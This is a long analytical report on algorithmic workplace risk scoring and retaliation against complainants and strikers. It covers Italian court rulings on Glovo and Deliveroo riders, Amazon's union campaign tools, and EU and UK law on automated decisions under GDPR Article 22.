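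In the memo *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees*, Abruzzo (2022), then general counsel of the US labour board, wrote that an employer may break the law if an algorithm bases discipline on protected activity, and does break it if it applies production quotas selectively to get rid of union supporters. Neither description clearly fits a score that responds to copied files without any information about why the employee copied them. The general counsel's office withdrew the memo in February 2025, after the change of president.

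If a manager is vindictive, the employer can give the decision to someone else. But if the score itself burdens people who complain, the employer can correct it only by changing the indicators, the thresholds or the training data, because a fair-minded manager using the same score would still receive 25 false flags instead of five.

Many cases probably involve both accident and deliberate choice. For example, a score may flag a complainant by accident, and a manager who would have dismissed the alert for anyone else lets it stand. Or an employer that did not set out to punish people who report concerns may learn that its score often flags them, and keep using it. Whether a court would call either case retaliation depends on the legal tests of motive.

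### How one flag leads to the next

Employers often monitor a flagged worker more closely, so they find more breaches, including ones that colleagues commit just as often. These breaches go into the worker's record and raise the score, which seems to justify still more monitoring.

Suppose two office workers each break a minor rule ten times in a year, and their employer gives a final warning after three recorded breaches. Ordinary monitoring catches one breach in ten, so the first worker has about a 7% chance of a final warning. A risk score has wrongly flagged the second worker for data theft, so that worker is monitored more closely. This monitoring catches six breaches in ten, which raises the chance of a final warning to about 99%. On average, the first worker's file will show one breach and the second worker's will show six, although they behaved identically. A reviewer who compares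 the files may well conclude that the flag was right.

Microsoft offers part of this loop as a setting. Its "risk score boosters" raise the scores of people in priority groups and of anyone found in an earlier case to have broken a policy. Microsoft says a dashboard also shows each person's number of confirmed violations. Closer monitoring makes sense if the finding was sound and the violation serious, but the violation may be a minor breach that a reviewer came across while looking into a false alert.

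Requiring more evidence before flagging anyone may not reduce false detections. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) tests this in a mathematical model of honeypots, which are decoys set up to expose people looking for things to steal. A rule that requires three stages of evidence produces fewer false detections if nothing else changes. But it also misses more malicious insiders, so the employer has to add decoys to catch as many as before, and the added decoys can cause more false detections than the rule prevents. In one configuration, the chance of eventually flagging a harmless employee is above 99.99%. The result depends on the values chosen for the model, so it cannot show how often this happens in real companies.

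An accusation can also keep harming a person after the case against them collapses. HSToday describes an employee named Chen who still could not work after prosecutors dropped federal charges, because of allegations such as "untrustworthiness" and "lack of candor". Court documents suggest that the people handling the case focused too much on negative events and failed to consider more plausible explanations. These were human errors, but a reviewer working from a list of alerts could easily repeat them, because the list leaves out the ordinary work that would put the alerts in context.

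### The effect on colleagues

Workers seldom know why a colleague has lost access to a system or received a warning. If the colleague had recently complained, other workers may reasonably suspect a connection, and an employer that keeps its scoring rules secret will find it hard to persuade them otherwise. A false positive can therefore discourage others from speaking up even when nobody retaliated.

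Even a small risk of dismissal may be enough to stop a worker from raising a concern. Everyone in a building benefits when a worker reports a blocked fire exit, but only that worker risks her job. Suppose a clear exit is worth €200 to her and losing the job would cost her €20,000. If money were all that mattered to her, she would stay silent whenever she believed reporting raised her risk of dismissal by more than one percentage point.

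Some workers may also avoid the lawful steps that come before a complaint, such as opening a safety file or talking to a union representative. Abruzzo cites labour board rulings that photographing workers' protests "tends to create fear among employees of future reprisals". Frerick and colleagues argue that continuous monitoring also discourages conversations that build trust between workers. They cite surveys of union organisers in which the share of union elections with electronic surveillance rose from 14% in 1999 to 32% in 2021. These figures do not measure how many campaigns never began because of surveillance.

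Employers can be harmed too. Gelman and colleagues suggest that malicious insiders who know about monitoring may move to channels the company does not watch. Employees with an honest concern could do the same, and the company might first hear about a problem from a journalist.

### When scoring can restrain managers

Managers retaliated against workers long before employers had risk scores. A supervisor with complete discretion can say that a complainant has a bad attitude, and nobody can check whether that is true. Defenders of automation can argue that a fixed rule gives managers less opportunity to act on grudges, and that logging each decision creates evidence.

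Suppose a company has a rule that anyone who spends more than 30 minutes off task in a day gets a warning, and 40 people exceed this limit in a month, including one who has complained about safety. If the company warns all 40, it has a good defense against a charge of retaliation, but if it warns only the complainant, its own records are evidence against it. A manager who knows this has a reason not to use the rule to retaliate, because punishing the complainant would mean punishing 39 other people too.

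This works only if the company fixed the rule before the complaint and keeps a dated record of any later change. Otherwise someone can lower a threshold or add a name to a watchlist after the complaint, and the software will apply the new setting consistently.

The company must also enforce the rule against everyone who breaks it. Amazon's managers at Staten Island had to question only the worst offender on each shift, so others over the limit could go unquestioned. Strict enforcement stops managers from sparing friends or punishing enemies, but it also stops them from excusing someone who felt ill.

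Finally, the worker must be able to obtain the records, including those showing how the company treated other people. California's privacy law gives workers access to the data their employer collects about them, and Frerick and colleagues note that a worker can authorise a union to make the request. The complainant's own file would show only that she broke the rule, but a union that gathered files from all 40 workers could show that the other 39 had broken it without receiving a warning. However, the law does not let workers sue to enforce these rights, so a union whose request is ignored has to rely on the state to act.

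These conditions restrain only a company's managers. Even if the company meets all of them and applies the score evenly, a score that responds to copied files and outside emails would still wrongly flag 25 of the 500 employees who reported a concern.

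## Where has such retaliation been documented?

The strongest evidence comes from Italian court rulings on how Glovo and Deliveroo treated couriers who went on strike or spoke out. The American evidence comes mainly from interviews, leaked documents and the files of labour disputes. Nearly all of it concerns unions. The case closest to whistleblowing began with a limit on how much cash a courier could hold rather than a prediction of his behaviour.

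| Case | Kind of evidence | Did a worker lose work? |
|---|---|---|
| Glovo rider in Palermo, 2020 | Court finding | Yes, one rider for more than three months |
| Deliveroo's rider ranking, 2020 | Court finding | Strikers risked losing shifts, but the court identified no individual |
| Glovo's excellence score, 2023 | Court finding | The same |
| Amazon's campaign in Bessemer, 2021 | Academic study | Some workers alleged it |
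| Amazon's tools for mapping union activity, 2020 | Leaked documents | The documents do not show it |

### The rider who complained on television

Marco Tuttolomondo delivered food in Palermo for Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, and in 2019 he worked close to 40 hours a week. In late January 2020, he and a local union secretary met a company representative. Tuttolomondo complained that the platform had blocked his account for several days and had not given him protective equipment. On 11 February he criticised riders' working conditions on a regional television programme. At a second meeting, on 24 February, he said he would sue.

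A week later he exceeded the platform's automatic limit on cash from customers, and on 2 March the platform messaged him to deposit €170 within 24 hours. The system suspended him the next morning. He transferred €100 that day and €200 the day after. Under the platform's rules, paying should have ended the suspension, but his account stayed blocked. He emailed three times and received only automatic replies. Foodinho restored his access on 12 June, 100 days after his second payment, but did not tell him until August.

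Foodinho blamed the rider's suspension on an unspecified error, but the Tribunale di Palermo (2020), a court of first instance, did not believe it. By June the company had received the rider's emails, a letter contesting his dismissal and a request for his personal data, so it had had several chances to notice a mistake. The suspension also came eight days after he threatened to sue, suggesting that it was a punishment.

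Foodinho argued that only two employees had known about the television programme and that neither had told senior managers. The judge declined to hear the two employees because their evidence could not rule out that the company had learned of the programme some other way. The company also said that Tuttolomondo had sent offensive emails and abused its representative. The judge counted this against the company, reasoning that if Tuttolomondo's behaviour was the problem, it could have started disciplinary proceedings, in which it would have had to prove its case, rather than keeping him offline.

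The judge was more certain about the failure to restore the account than about the original suspension. Software suspended the rider under a rule that applied to every rider, and the company then withheld the reactivation due under the same rule. This selective enforcement of a neutral rule, described earlier, required neither access to the software's settings nor false data.

The court also decided that Tuttolomondo was an employee. According to Aloisi's *Demystifying Flexibility, Exposing the Algorithmic Boss*, this was the first time an Italian court had put a food-delivery rider in a standard employment relationship. Employee status gave him the protection against dismissal that self-employed riders lack. The judge found that retaliation was the only motive, but based the remedy on the fact that Foodinho had never told him in writing that it was dismissing him, so the dismissal had no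 legal effect. The court ordered the company to reinstate him and pay him €1,407.94 for every month since 4 March, plus €13,313.41 in wages he should have earned before then.

The judge was able to find retaliation without examining how any algorithm worked, because the dates, bank transfers and unanswered emails were enough evidence. A worker whose score had merely fallen after a complaint would have had much less evidence.

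### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Three unions brought the Bologna case against Deliveroo in December 2019, with no individual claimant. They sued over the score that determined when riders could book their shifts. Each Monday the company opened the following week's calendar to riders in three groups, and later groups could choose only from the remaining shifts. Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups, told the court how many hours he could usually book from each.

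| Calendar opened at | Riders admitted | Hours Prisco could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The best-scoring 15% | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | 1 or 2, sometimes none |

A rider's group depended on two measures, reliability and peak participation, both calculated over the last 14 days that counted as worked. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Peak participation counted how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. A rider who joined a strike on a Saturday evening could therefore lose points on both.

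Prisco said that late cancellations had lowered his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. He estimated that he lost between 11 and 16 hours of work a week as a result. Deliveroo never disclosed its formula, but if reliability was the share of booked sessions a rider attended, missing one session in 20 would have lowered it by five points.

The ranking probably hurt strikers most when few riders joined the strike. Each group was a fixed share of the riders, so a strike that everybody joined would have lowered all the scores and left most riders in the same group, while a few strikers would have fallen behind everyone who worked. A union official testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future shifts as well as the day's pay.

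Deliveroo argued that a striking rider could avoid any penalty by logging in and refusing every order, or by cancelling the session before it began. The Tribunale di Bologna rejected both suggestions in its order of 31 December 2020. The app let riders log in only from inside the delivery zone, so a rider would have had to turn up at work to strike. Cancelling early would have let the company find a replacement, defeating the purpose of the strike. Deliveroo also pointed out that riders could work without booking, but the judge thought this would seldom help because bookings could fill most or all of the available sessions.

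The company's main defence was that the system had no information about why a rider was absent. The judge held that this was the problem, because treating a striker like someone who stayed at home for a trivial reason is indirect discrimination. Such discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not the employer intended harm. Italian law bans discrimination over "personal convictions", and the country's supreme court had already decided that these include union membership and activity.

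Deliveroo was able to take the reason for a rider's absence into account. Its own witness described two exceptions, one for accidents that kept a rider off consecutive shifts and one for platform failures. In those cases staff used a program that simulated the rider's attendance or removed the absence from the statistics. The judge concluded that the company had deliberately chosen to treat all other absences alike.

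This finding differs from the one in Palermo. The judge found that the score could penalise strikers and that Deliveroo had not justified it. The unions alleged that Deliveroo had introduced the ranking when riders began to organise strikes in 2017 and 2018, but the judge did not rule that it was meant to punish strikers. The case also did not establish how many strikers had lost shifts or how many hours they had lost.

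Deliveroo had dropped the ranking on 2 November 2020, weeks before the ruling, so the court had no ongoing practice to stop. It ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and in its riders' help pages, to pay for an extract in a national newspaper, and to pay €50,000 to the unions. The riders received nothing. According to NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a handbook from one of the unions in the case, an appeal court upheld the ruling on 14 December 2023.

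### A second ruling on strikes

In November 2023 the Palermo court heard a similar case against Foodinho, over whether the company's excellence score discriminated against riders (Tribunale di Palermo, 2023). NIdiL CGIL, again a party, writes that the court found the measure of missed shifts discriminatory because it counted a lawful strike as an unexplained absence. The court awarded the unions €40,000 and ordered Foodinho to consult them and then draw up a plan to remove the effects of the discrimination.

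The unions alleged that the company's face checks discriminated by geographic origin, but the court found no such discrimination. It did object to the rewards for making many deliveries and working at busy times. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that these rewards put disabled riders, older riders and those with particular family circumstances at a disadvantage.

Under the weights that Foodinho used in Florence, missed shifts made up only 5% of a rider's score, so they could lower the score by at most a quarter of a point out of five. Another 62% depended on orders delivered and work during the busiest hours. A striker delivers fewer orders and may miss those hours, so the score could still fall after a strike even if the company removed the penalty for missed shifts.

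Companies can also punish union members without any score. NIdiL CGIL describes a 2021 judgment against Social Food, a delivery company in Palermo. The company ended a rider's contract early because he refused to sign new terms that his union opposed. The appeal court declared the termination void and awarded him his pay up to the contract's original end date. The reason for his dismissal was easy to establish because the company had openly made him choose between signing and leaving.

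### Amazon's campaign in Bessemer

The most detailed American study, *Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025), examines how Amazon used algorithmic management to oppose unionization at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where employees voted in 2021 on whether to join a union. Amazon mostly used its systems to influence workers during the campaign. Wiggin interviewed 42 workers and obtained documents from labour board proceedings through a freedom of information request.

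Wiggin calls one of the tactics "algorithmic slack-cutting". Before the vote, Amazon enforced its quotas less strictly and stopped automatically dismissing workers who missed them, according to Daniel Boguslaw's report on the study in *The American Prospect*. It also sent human resources managers onto the warehouse floor to answer complaints that its personnel system was robotic and unresponsive. Amazon has denied since 2019 that software dismisses its workers, so the claim about automatic dismissals is disputed.

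Relaxing discipline is an attempt to win votes rather than a punishment, so it does not count as retaliation in the sense used here. It does show that managers could change how strictly the system treated a whole warehouse during a union campaign. They could reverse this just as easily after the vote, and workers who understood that might have seen the leniency as a warning.

Amazon also used the devices that directed people's work to display messages against the union and ask questions that workers believed were meant to find out how they would vote. It sent more messages through the app that employees needed for shift changes, overtime offers and pay records, so they could hardly switch it off. At compulsory meetings about the union, staff scanned workers in a way that brought up their productivity and disciplinary records. This could intimidate workers without an explicit threat by reminding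 them of a final warning.

The study also describes a programme that monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, as well as websites and forums. Its stated purpose was to capture and sort posts for possible investigation, including warehouse workers' complaints and plans for strikes. Some employees told Wiggin that Amazon had dismissed them for posting about working conditions. This is the study's most direct evidence of retaliation, but it rests on the workers' own accounts and concerns the reading of posts, which a company can do without scoring anyone.

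The union lost by 1,798 votes to 738, with 5,867 people eligible to vote. Boguslaw takes the result as proof that the system of surveillance and discipline is highly effective, but the vote cannot prove this because nobody knows how the same workers would have voted without the system, and Amazon also campaigned in more traditional ways. Labour board officials called a second election over claims that the company had illegally influenced the first. Both sides contested that result too, so the board ordered a third.

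### How common such tactics are

Reiber and colleagues also draw on the Bessemer campaign in their study of three employers. They began with documents the first author already knew, then followed citations, searched the web and read labour board files. They summarised what they found and coded each instance in which technology had helped an employer oppose a union. They found 95 instances: 47 at Amazon, 28 at Starbucks and 20 at Boston University. Surveillance was the largest group, with 33.

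Similar tactics recur at very different employers, but the counts don't measure how common they are, because the researchers chose three campaigns in which journalists and academics had already reported a large role for technology. Their search terms included "union busting", which tends to turn up accusations. The first author took part in the Boston University campaign and wrote some of the documents in the sample, as the paper discloses. The study also excludes platform workers, so it has no cases like those in Italy.

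Reiber and colleagues dropped a fifth tactic, stalling, because they found clear examples only at Amazon. The main example was an automated personnel system that refused workers the adjustments they needed. Amazon later had people review these requests, which gave workers less reason to unionise. It made this change, like the relaxation of quotas, when workers had a union to turn to.

The surveys of union organisers mentioned earlier, in which the share of elections with electronic surveillance more than doubled between 1999 and 2021, give a better idea of the trend. Part of this rise probably reflects the spread of digital monitoring to workplaces of every kind. Organisers can also report only what they notice. They may see a new camera or hear that a manager has quoted a private message, but they would rarely know whether a score had determined whom the company watched. The surveys are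 therefore evidence that surveillance during union campaigns has become more common, but they do not show how often employers used the information they collected to dismiss somebody.

### Tools that predict organising

Leaked documents show that Amazon wanted to know where unions might gain support. Besides the tool that ranked Whole Foods stores, it planned a system called the geoSPatial Operating Console, or SPOC. According to a 2020 memo obtained by the news site Vox and quoted by Boguslaw, the system would help the company analyse around 40 datasets. Several concerned unions, including the location of local branches, the flow of union grant money and activism at Whole Foods. One proposed use was a "Union Relationship Map", which the memo did not explain.

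These documents are good evidence of what Amazon was interested in, because the company wrote them for its own use. But the memo only describes what the system would do. Both tools assessed places or organisations, so neither gave an individual worker a score that could trigger a warning.

A score for a store can still affect the people who work there. Suppose that 5 of a store's 100 employees are organising, and that a high score leads the company to watch all 100 more closely. It will then record more minor breaches by the organisers and by the other 95. If managers punish only the organisers' breaches, the score will have made retaliation easier even though it does not identify any individual. The leaked documents do not show whether this happened at Amazon.

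### Why whistleblower cases are scarce

There appears to be no published case of an employer punishing an employee for reporting wrongdoing after insider-risk software gave that person a high score. Forcepoint, a vendor, offered a "Whistleblowing" model to look for whistleblowers, but this does not show that a customer acted on the results. Tuttolomondo's case comes closest, since he complained publicly about missing safety equipment. But he did so alongside his union, and the cash he was holding triggered his suspension.

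The lack of cases is weak evidence that such retaliation is rare, because strikers can discover and prove retaliation much more easily than other workers. A strike is public, so the company cannot easily deny knowing about it, and a rider who loses priority the following week can see the connection. Unions can compare what happened to many members. In Italy they can also sue over collective discrimination without identifying a victim, which is how the Bologna case reached court.

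An employee who reports fraud usually acts alone and may have hidden the report from colleagues. The score is confidential, and if the employer bases the dismissal on something else found in the investigation, the employee has little reason to bring the case that would document the retaliation.

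## What protection does GDPR Article 22 give?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, mainly governs how organisations collect, use and store personal data, but Article 22 limits the decisions they may leave to software. The article protects anyone whose data an organisation processes, so self-employed couriers as well as employees can rely on it. But it covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", and companies accused of dismissing people by algorithm usually reply that a person made the decision.

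### What the article covers

The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the last word on the meaning of EU law, held that the article applies only if three conditions are met.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision. The court reads "decision" broadly, to include any measure that significantly affects a person and sometimes the calculation of a score. The article would therefore probably still cover an account block that a platform calls a security measure rather than a decision.

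Article 22 also applies only if the decision is based solely on automated processing. A person's involvement takes the decision outside the article only if that person reviews it meaningfully. This test comes from guidelines by Europe's data protection authorities, summarised in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023).

Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A dismissal clearly qualifies because it ends a contract, and a deactivation that cuts off someone's income should too. It is less certain whether smaller penalties qualify. A brief block on bulk downloads probably doesn't, but a week without email might. A written warning is hard to classify, because its main effect may come later.

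The GDPR's drafters had work in mind when they listed the kinds of profiling that concerned them. The list in Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, includes predictions about a person's performance at work, reliability and behaviour.

### Exceptions and safeguards

An organisation may still make such a decision by software alone in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
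- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Consent is a weak basis at work, because someone who fears for their job can hardly refuse. The contract exception is more important. A platform with tens of thousands of couriers can argue that it could not perform its contracts if people had to check every sign of fraud. That argument is fairly strong for holding back a suspicious payment within seconds, but much weaker for closing an account permanently, since a person could review the case the next day.

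An employer that relies on a contract or on consent must let the worker obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. These rights can help a courier whose app wrongly recorded a detour. But Article 22 does not require the employer to listen to the worker before acting, or to pay for work lost in the meantime, and the person who intervenes may uphold the decision.

Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data, which includes data revealing trade union membership. Even where an exception applies, a solely automated decision may not be based on such data unless the worker has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. This would prevent a platform from using union membership in a deactivation score. It is less clear whether the rule covers an attendance score that counts strike days as absences, though a worker could argue that those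 absences reveal membership. The list of sensitive data does not include having reported wrongdoing.

Workers need information to use any of these rights. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, whether or not it makes automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. A driver could use the general right to obtain the location data for a disputed trip, and Article 15(1)(h) to learn why the software treated the trip as fraud.

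### A ban or a right to object

Because Article 22 describes a "right", lawyers disagreed about whether it bans the automated decisions it covers or only lets people object to them. If it only let people object, an employer could let software dismiss everyone below a threshold and have a person review only the cases of those who complained. The article's wording supports the second reading, and so does its position in a chapter of rights that people usually have to claim, such as the right to have data erased.

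The exceptions, however, suggest that the basic rule gives people more than a right to demand human intervention. A worker who has consented to an automated decision still has that right, so if the basic rule gave no more, an employer would gain almost nothing from an exception.

In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 is "a prohibition in principle", so an employer can breach it even if nobody invokes it. This matters because dismissed workers often don't know that software made the decision. A regulator that finds such a system can also act without waiting for a worker to object.

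### How Uber's reviewers fared in court

Drivers for Uber and its Indian-owned competitor Ola tested these rules in Amsterdam, where the companies' European businesses could be sued. Most of the drivers worked in Britain.

Their earliest success was also the most far-reaching. In a case brought in October 2020 for three drivers from Britain and one from Lisbon, the court annulled Uber's decisions to dismiss them for alleged fraud because it held that the decisions were solely automated. It gave Uber a week to restore their accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The blog dates the order to 14 April 2021, but lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) date the judgment to 24 February. It appears to have been a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not respond, so it is weak evidence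 of how judges would decide a contested case.

On 11 March 2021 the same court ruled against drivers in a separate deactivation case. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary, describes four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said its risk team investigated every signal and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, adds that the team relied on internal protocols and its own experience. The court concluded that people had played a meaningful part, so Article 22 did not apply.

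The court did not test whether Uber's account was true. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that judges in Dutch civil cases treat a statement as proven if the other side does not dispute it, and the drivers had not disputed Uber's account. The drivers therefore could not get an explanation of the fraud software, though Uber did have to disclose the data behind its accusations.

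The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about the same reviewers. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Uber deactivation case, the company had closed the accounts without speaking to the drivers. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and considered their explanations before deciding.

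The appeal court found that Uber had not proved what its reviewers did. It did not find that two reviewers are too few, or that reviewers must always telephone the worker. This approach helps workers, who can seldom see how a company's risk team works. An employer that wants to rely on human review should be able to show what its reviewers read, whom they contacted and how often they rejected the software's flags.

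### Ola's fraud score and what the companies had to disclose

Ola gave each driver a "fraud probability score" and an earning profile, and it used automated systems to detect irregularities and assign trips. According to Eurofound, the lower court ordered access in 2021 to the data used for the score and profile. But the court found that the drivers had not shown that the earning profile, irregularity detection or trip assignment affected them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

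One Ola system did qualify. It deducted money from drivers for rides it classified as invalid. The court held that this significantly affected the driver's rights under the contract with Ola, so the company had to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time any European court had recognised a GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision.

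On appeal, the drivers won most of the remaining information they had requested from both companies, including how fraud scores worked, how drivers were matched with passengers and how fares were calculated. Metikoš writes that the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The court rejected one driver's request.

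Such an explanation might tell a driver that the system gave more weight to cancellations than to detours, without revealing the code or the exact formula. Uber and Ola argued that even this would expose trade secrets and help people evade the fraud checks. The court thought the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information, and that withholding everything was disproportionate.

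Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a judge called the failure "serious" and found that the company owed penalties of €4,000 a day, which by then totalled €584,000, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

The court did accept Uber's explanation to one driver as sufficient for the time being. An automated rule had compared the driver's completed rides with the cancelled rides that earned the driver a fee, and had flagged possible fraud because there were too many of those cancellations in a short period. A driver who knows this can respond to the accusation, for example by showing that passengers repeatedly failed to appear at a busy airport.

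The drivers who appealed gained access to data, an explanation of some decisions and a precedent about token human review. The 2023 rulings concerned information, so they did not restore any accounts or compensate anyone for lost income. A driver who learned that an accusation was false would still have had to seek reinstatement using that information.

### When a score is itself the decision

The Uber case left open what happens when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice answered that question in SCHUFA. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

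The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. On those facts, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court treated the calculation of the score as a decision in order to close a gap. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, the credit agency could refuse to explain the score on the ground that it had decided nothing. The bank could not explain the score either, because it usually did not know how the agency had calculated it. The court's reading made the agency responsible for meeting the conditions in Article 22.

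Not every score counts as a decision under the ruling. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. If a bank often lent to people with low scores, the result might be different. A worker relying on the judgment therefore needs evidence of how managers use the score, and the employer is likely to hold that evidence.

### What counts as an explanation

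In 2025 the court considered another credit scoring case. A phone company had refused a woman called CK a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that she could not pay. But the information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed a very good credit standing.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. It cannot satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or listing every step of the calculation, and the complexity of its software does not excuse it from explaining.

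An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value she was given for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding months so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice did not require all of this, and suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

That may be too little for a worker accused of fraud, because Freiesleben and colleagues considered explanations of this type weak grounds for overturning a decision. The worker can still use the general right of access to check the underlying data.

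The judgment is more helpful on trade secrets. An organisation that wants to protect one must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. An employer can therefore no longer refuse access just by saying that its software vendor's model is confidential.

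### A manager who always follows the score

Suppose a company's software scores employees for misconduct and proposes whom to dismiss, and a manager signs every dismissal letter. Whether Article 22 applies depends on what the manager does before signing.

The manager might approve 200 proposals in a four-hour afternoon, an average of 72 seconds each. That is hardly enough time to open a file and too little to ask the employee for an explanation. A court following the reasoning in the Uber appeal could find the review symbolic and treat the dismissals as solely automated.

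The approval rate can also help show whether managers review flags properly, but a court would need to know how reliable the score is before drawing a conclusion. At the invented company's looser threshold, about 93% of flagged workers were innocent, so a careful reviewer would have rejected most of the flags. But if a different score were right 95% of the time, a manager who agreed with it in 95% of cases might be reviewing them properly.

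Under SCHUFA, the employee can also argue that the score was already a decision because the manager drew strongly on it. This argument fits best if an outside firm calculates the score and sends it to employers who nearly always act on it. It fits less well if the employer runs the software itself, because the employer then has both the score and the power to dismiss, and the gap in legal protection that worried the court does not arise in the same way. The court's broad definition of a decision might still cover an in-house score, but SCHUFA did not settle that.

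| How the employer uses the score | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software dismisses the worker, and a person looks only if the worker complains | Yes |
| A manager signs without examining the case | Very probably, because the review is symbolic |
| An outside firm supplies the score and the manager almost always follows it | Probably, by analogy with SCHUFA |
| A manager examines each case but usually agrees with an in-house score | Uncertain |
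| A manager investigates independently and often rejects the score | Probably not |

If Article 22 applies, the employer must rely on one of its three exceptions. An employer would struggle to show that automated dismissal is necessary for an ordinary employment contract, because a manager is available to examine the case. A platform that must block a suspected impostor at midnight has a better argument, but only until someone can compare the photographs.

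### Where the protection runs out

Article 22 does not protect a worker whose case a competent person has genuinely reviewed, even if the score strongly influenced that person. The Amsterdam appeal court limited the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) in the same way. Metikoš criticises this limit because a worker has just as much need to understand an algorithm that played a crucial part in a human decision. The wording of Article 15(1)(h) is ambiguous, and in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

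The narrow reading of Article 22 gives employers a reason to add a human reviewer. Workers benefit if the reviewer corrects mistakes. But if the reviewer trusts the score too much, the worker may lose both the article's protection and the explanation that could have exposed the error.

Enforcement is also slow. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. CK had a final, enforceable order for an explanation in October 2019, but the authority in Vienna refused to enforce it, and she was still in court in 2025. A courier who has lost their income cannot wait that long, and many would not risk legal costs for an explanation that might not get their account back.

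Regulators can act for many workers at once, as the Dutch authority did when it fined Uber in August 2026 and the Italian one did in the Foodinho case. But the Dutch fine came at least three and a half years after the last deactivations it covered.

Workers can also sue as a group. In 2026 the foundation WIE International brought a collective action against Uber in the Netherlands for drivers in seven countries. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate rides. Economists working for the foundation estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour. The claim does not concern deactivation, but if it succeeds, it could bring drivers compensation that none of them could realistically have sought alone.

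### The EU's proposed change

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. One amendment would rewrite Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

The law firm Arendt presents this as a clarification. Supporters in industry reasonably argue that a person could make almost any decision given enough time, and if that alone made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would hardly ever apply. A clear rule would also spare companies from guessing how a court will read "necessary".

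EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The proposal would keep the same three exceptions, so it would not abolish the ban outright. But it would weaken a dismissed worker's best argument against the contract exception, which is that a manager could have examined the case.

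Other parts of the package could make it harder to find out what an employer's software does. Arendt notes that organisations could charge for excessive or unfounded access requests, or refuse them. In two of the 2021 Amsterdam cases, drivers had requested data to prove that they were employees, and a company might argue that such requests have little to do with privacy. A study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026).

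None of this was law in December 2026. Early that year, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the change to Article 22 had disappeared from a draft compromise between EU governments. The governments revised the text further before agreeing a negotiating position on 21 October, so their final position may differ from the draft EDRi described. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, writes that the European Parliament had not adopted its own position and that members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament was expected to decide in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and its negotiations with the governments can begin only after that. Until they agree on a final law, the existing Article 22 applies.

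### Britain's new rules

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone if they offer certain safeguards. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

A British employer must tell the worker about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The employer no longer has to show that the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Those limits remain, in revised form, only for decisions that use sensitive data. This includes data about trade union membership, so an employer still can't freely let software use that data to dismiss people.

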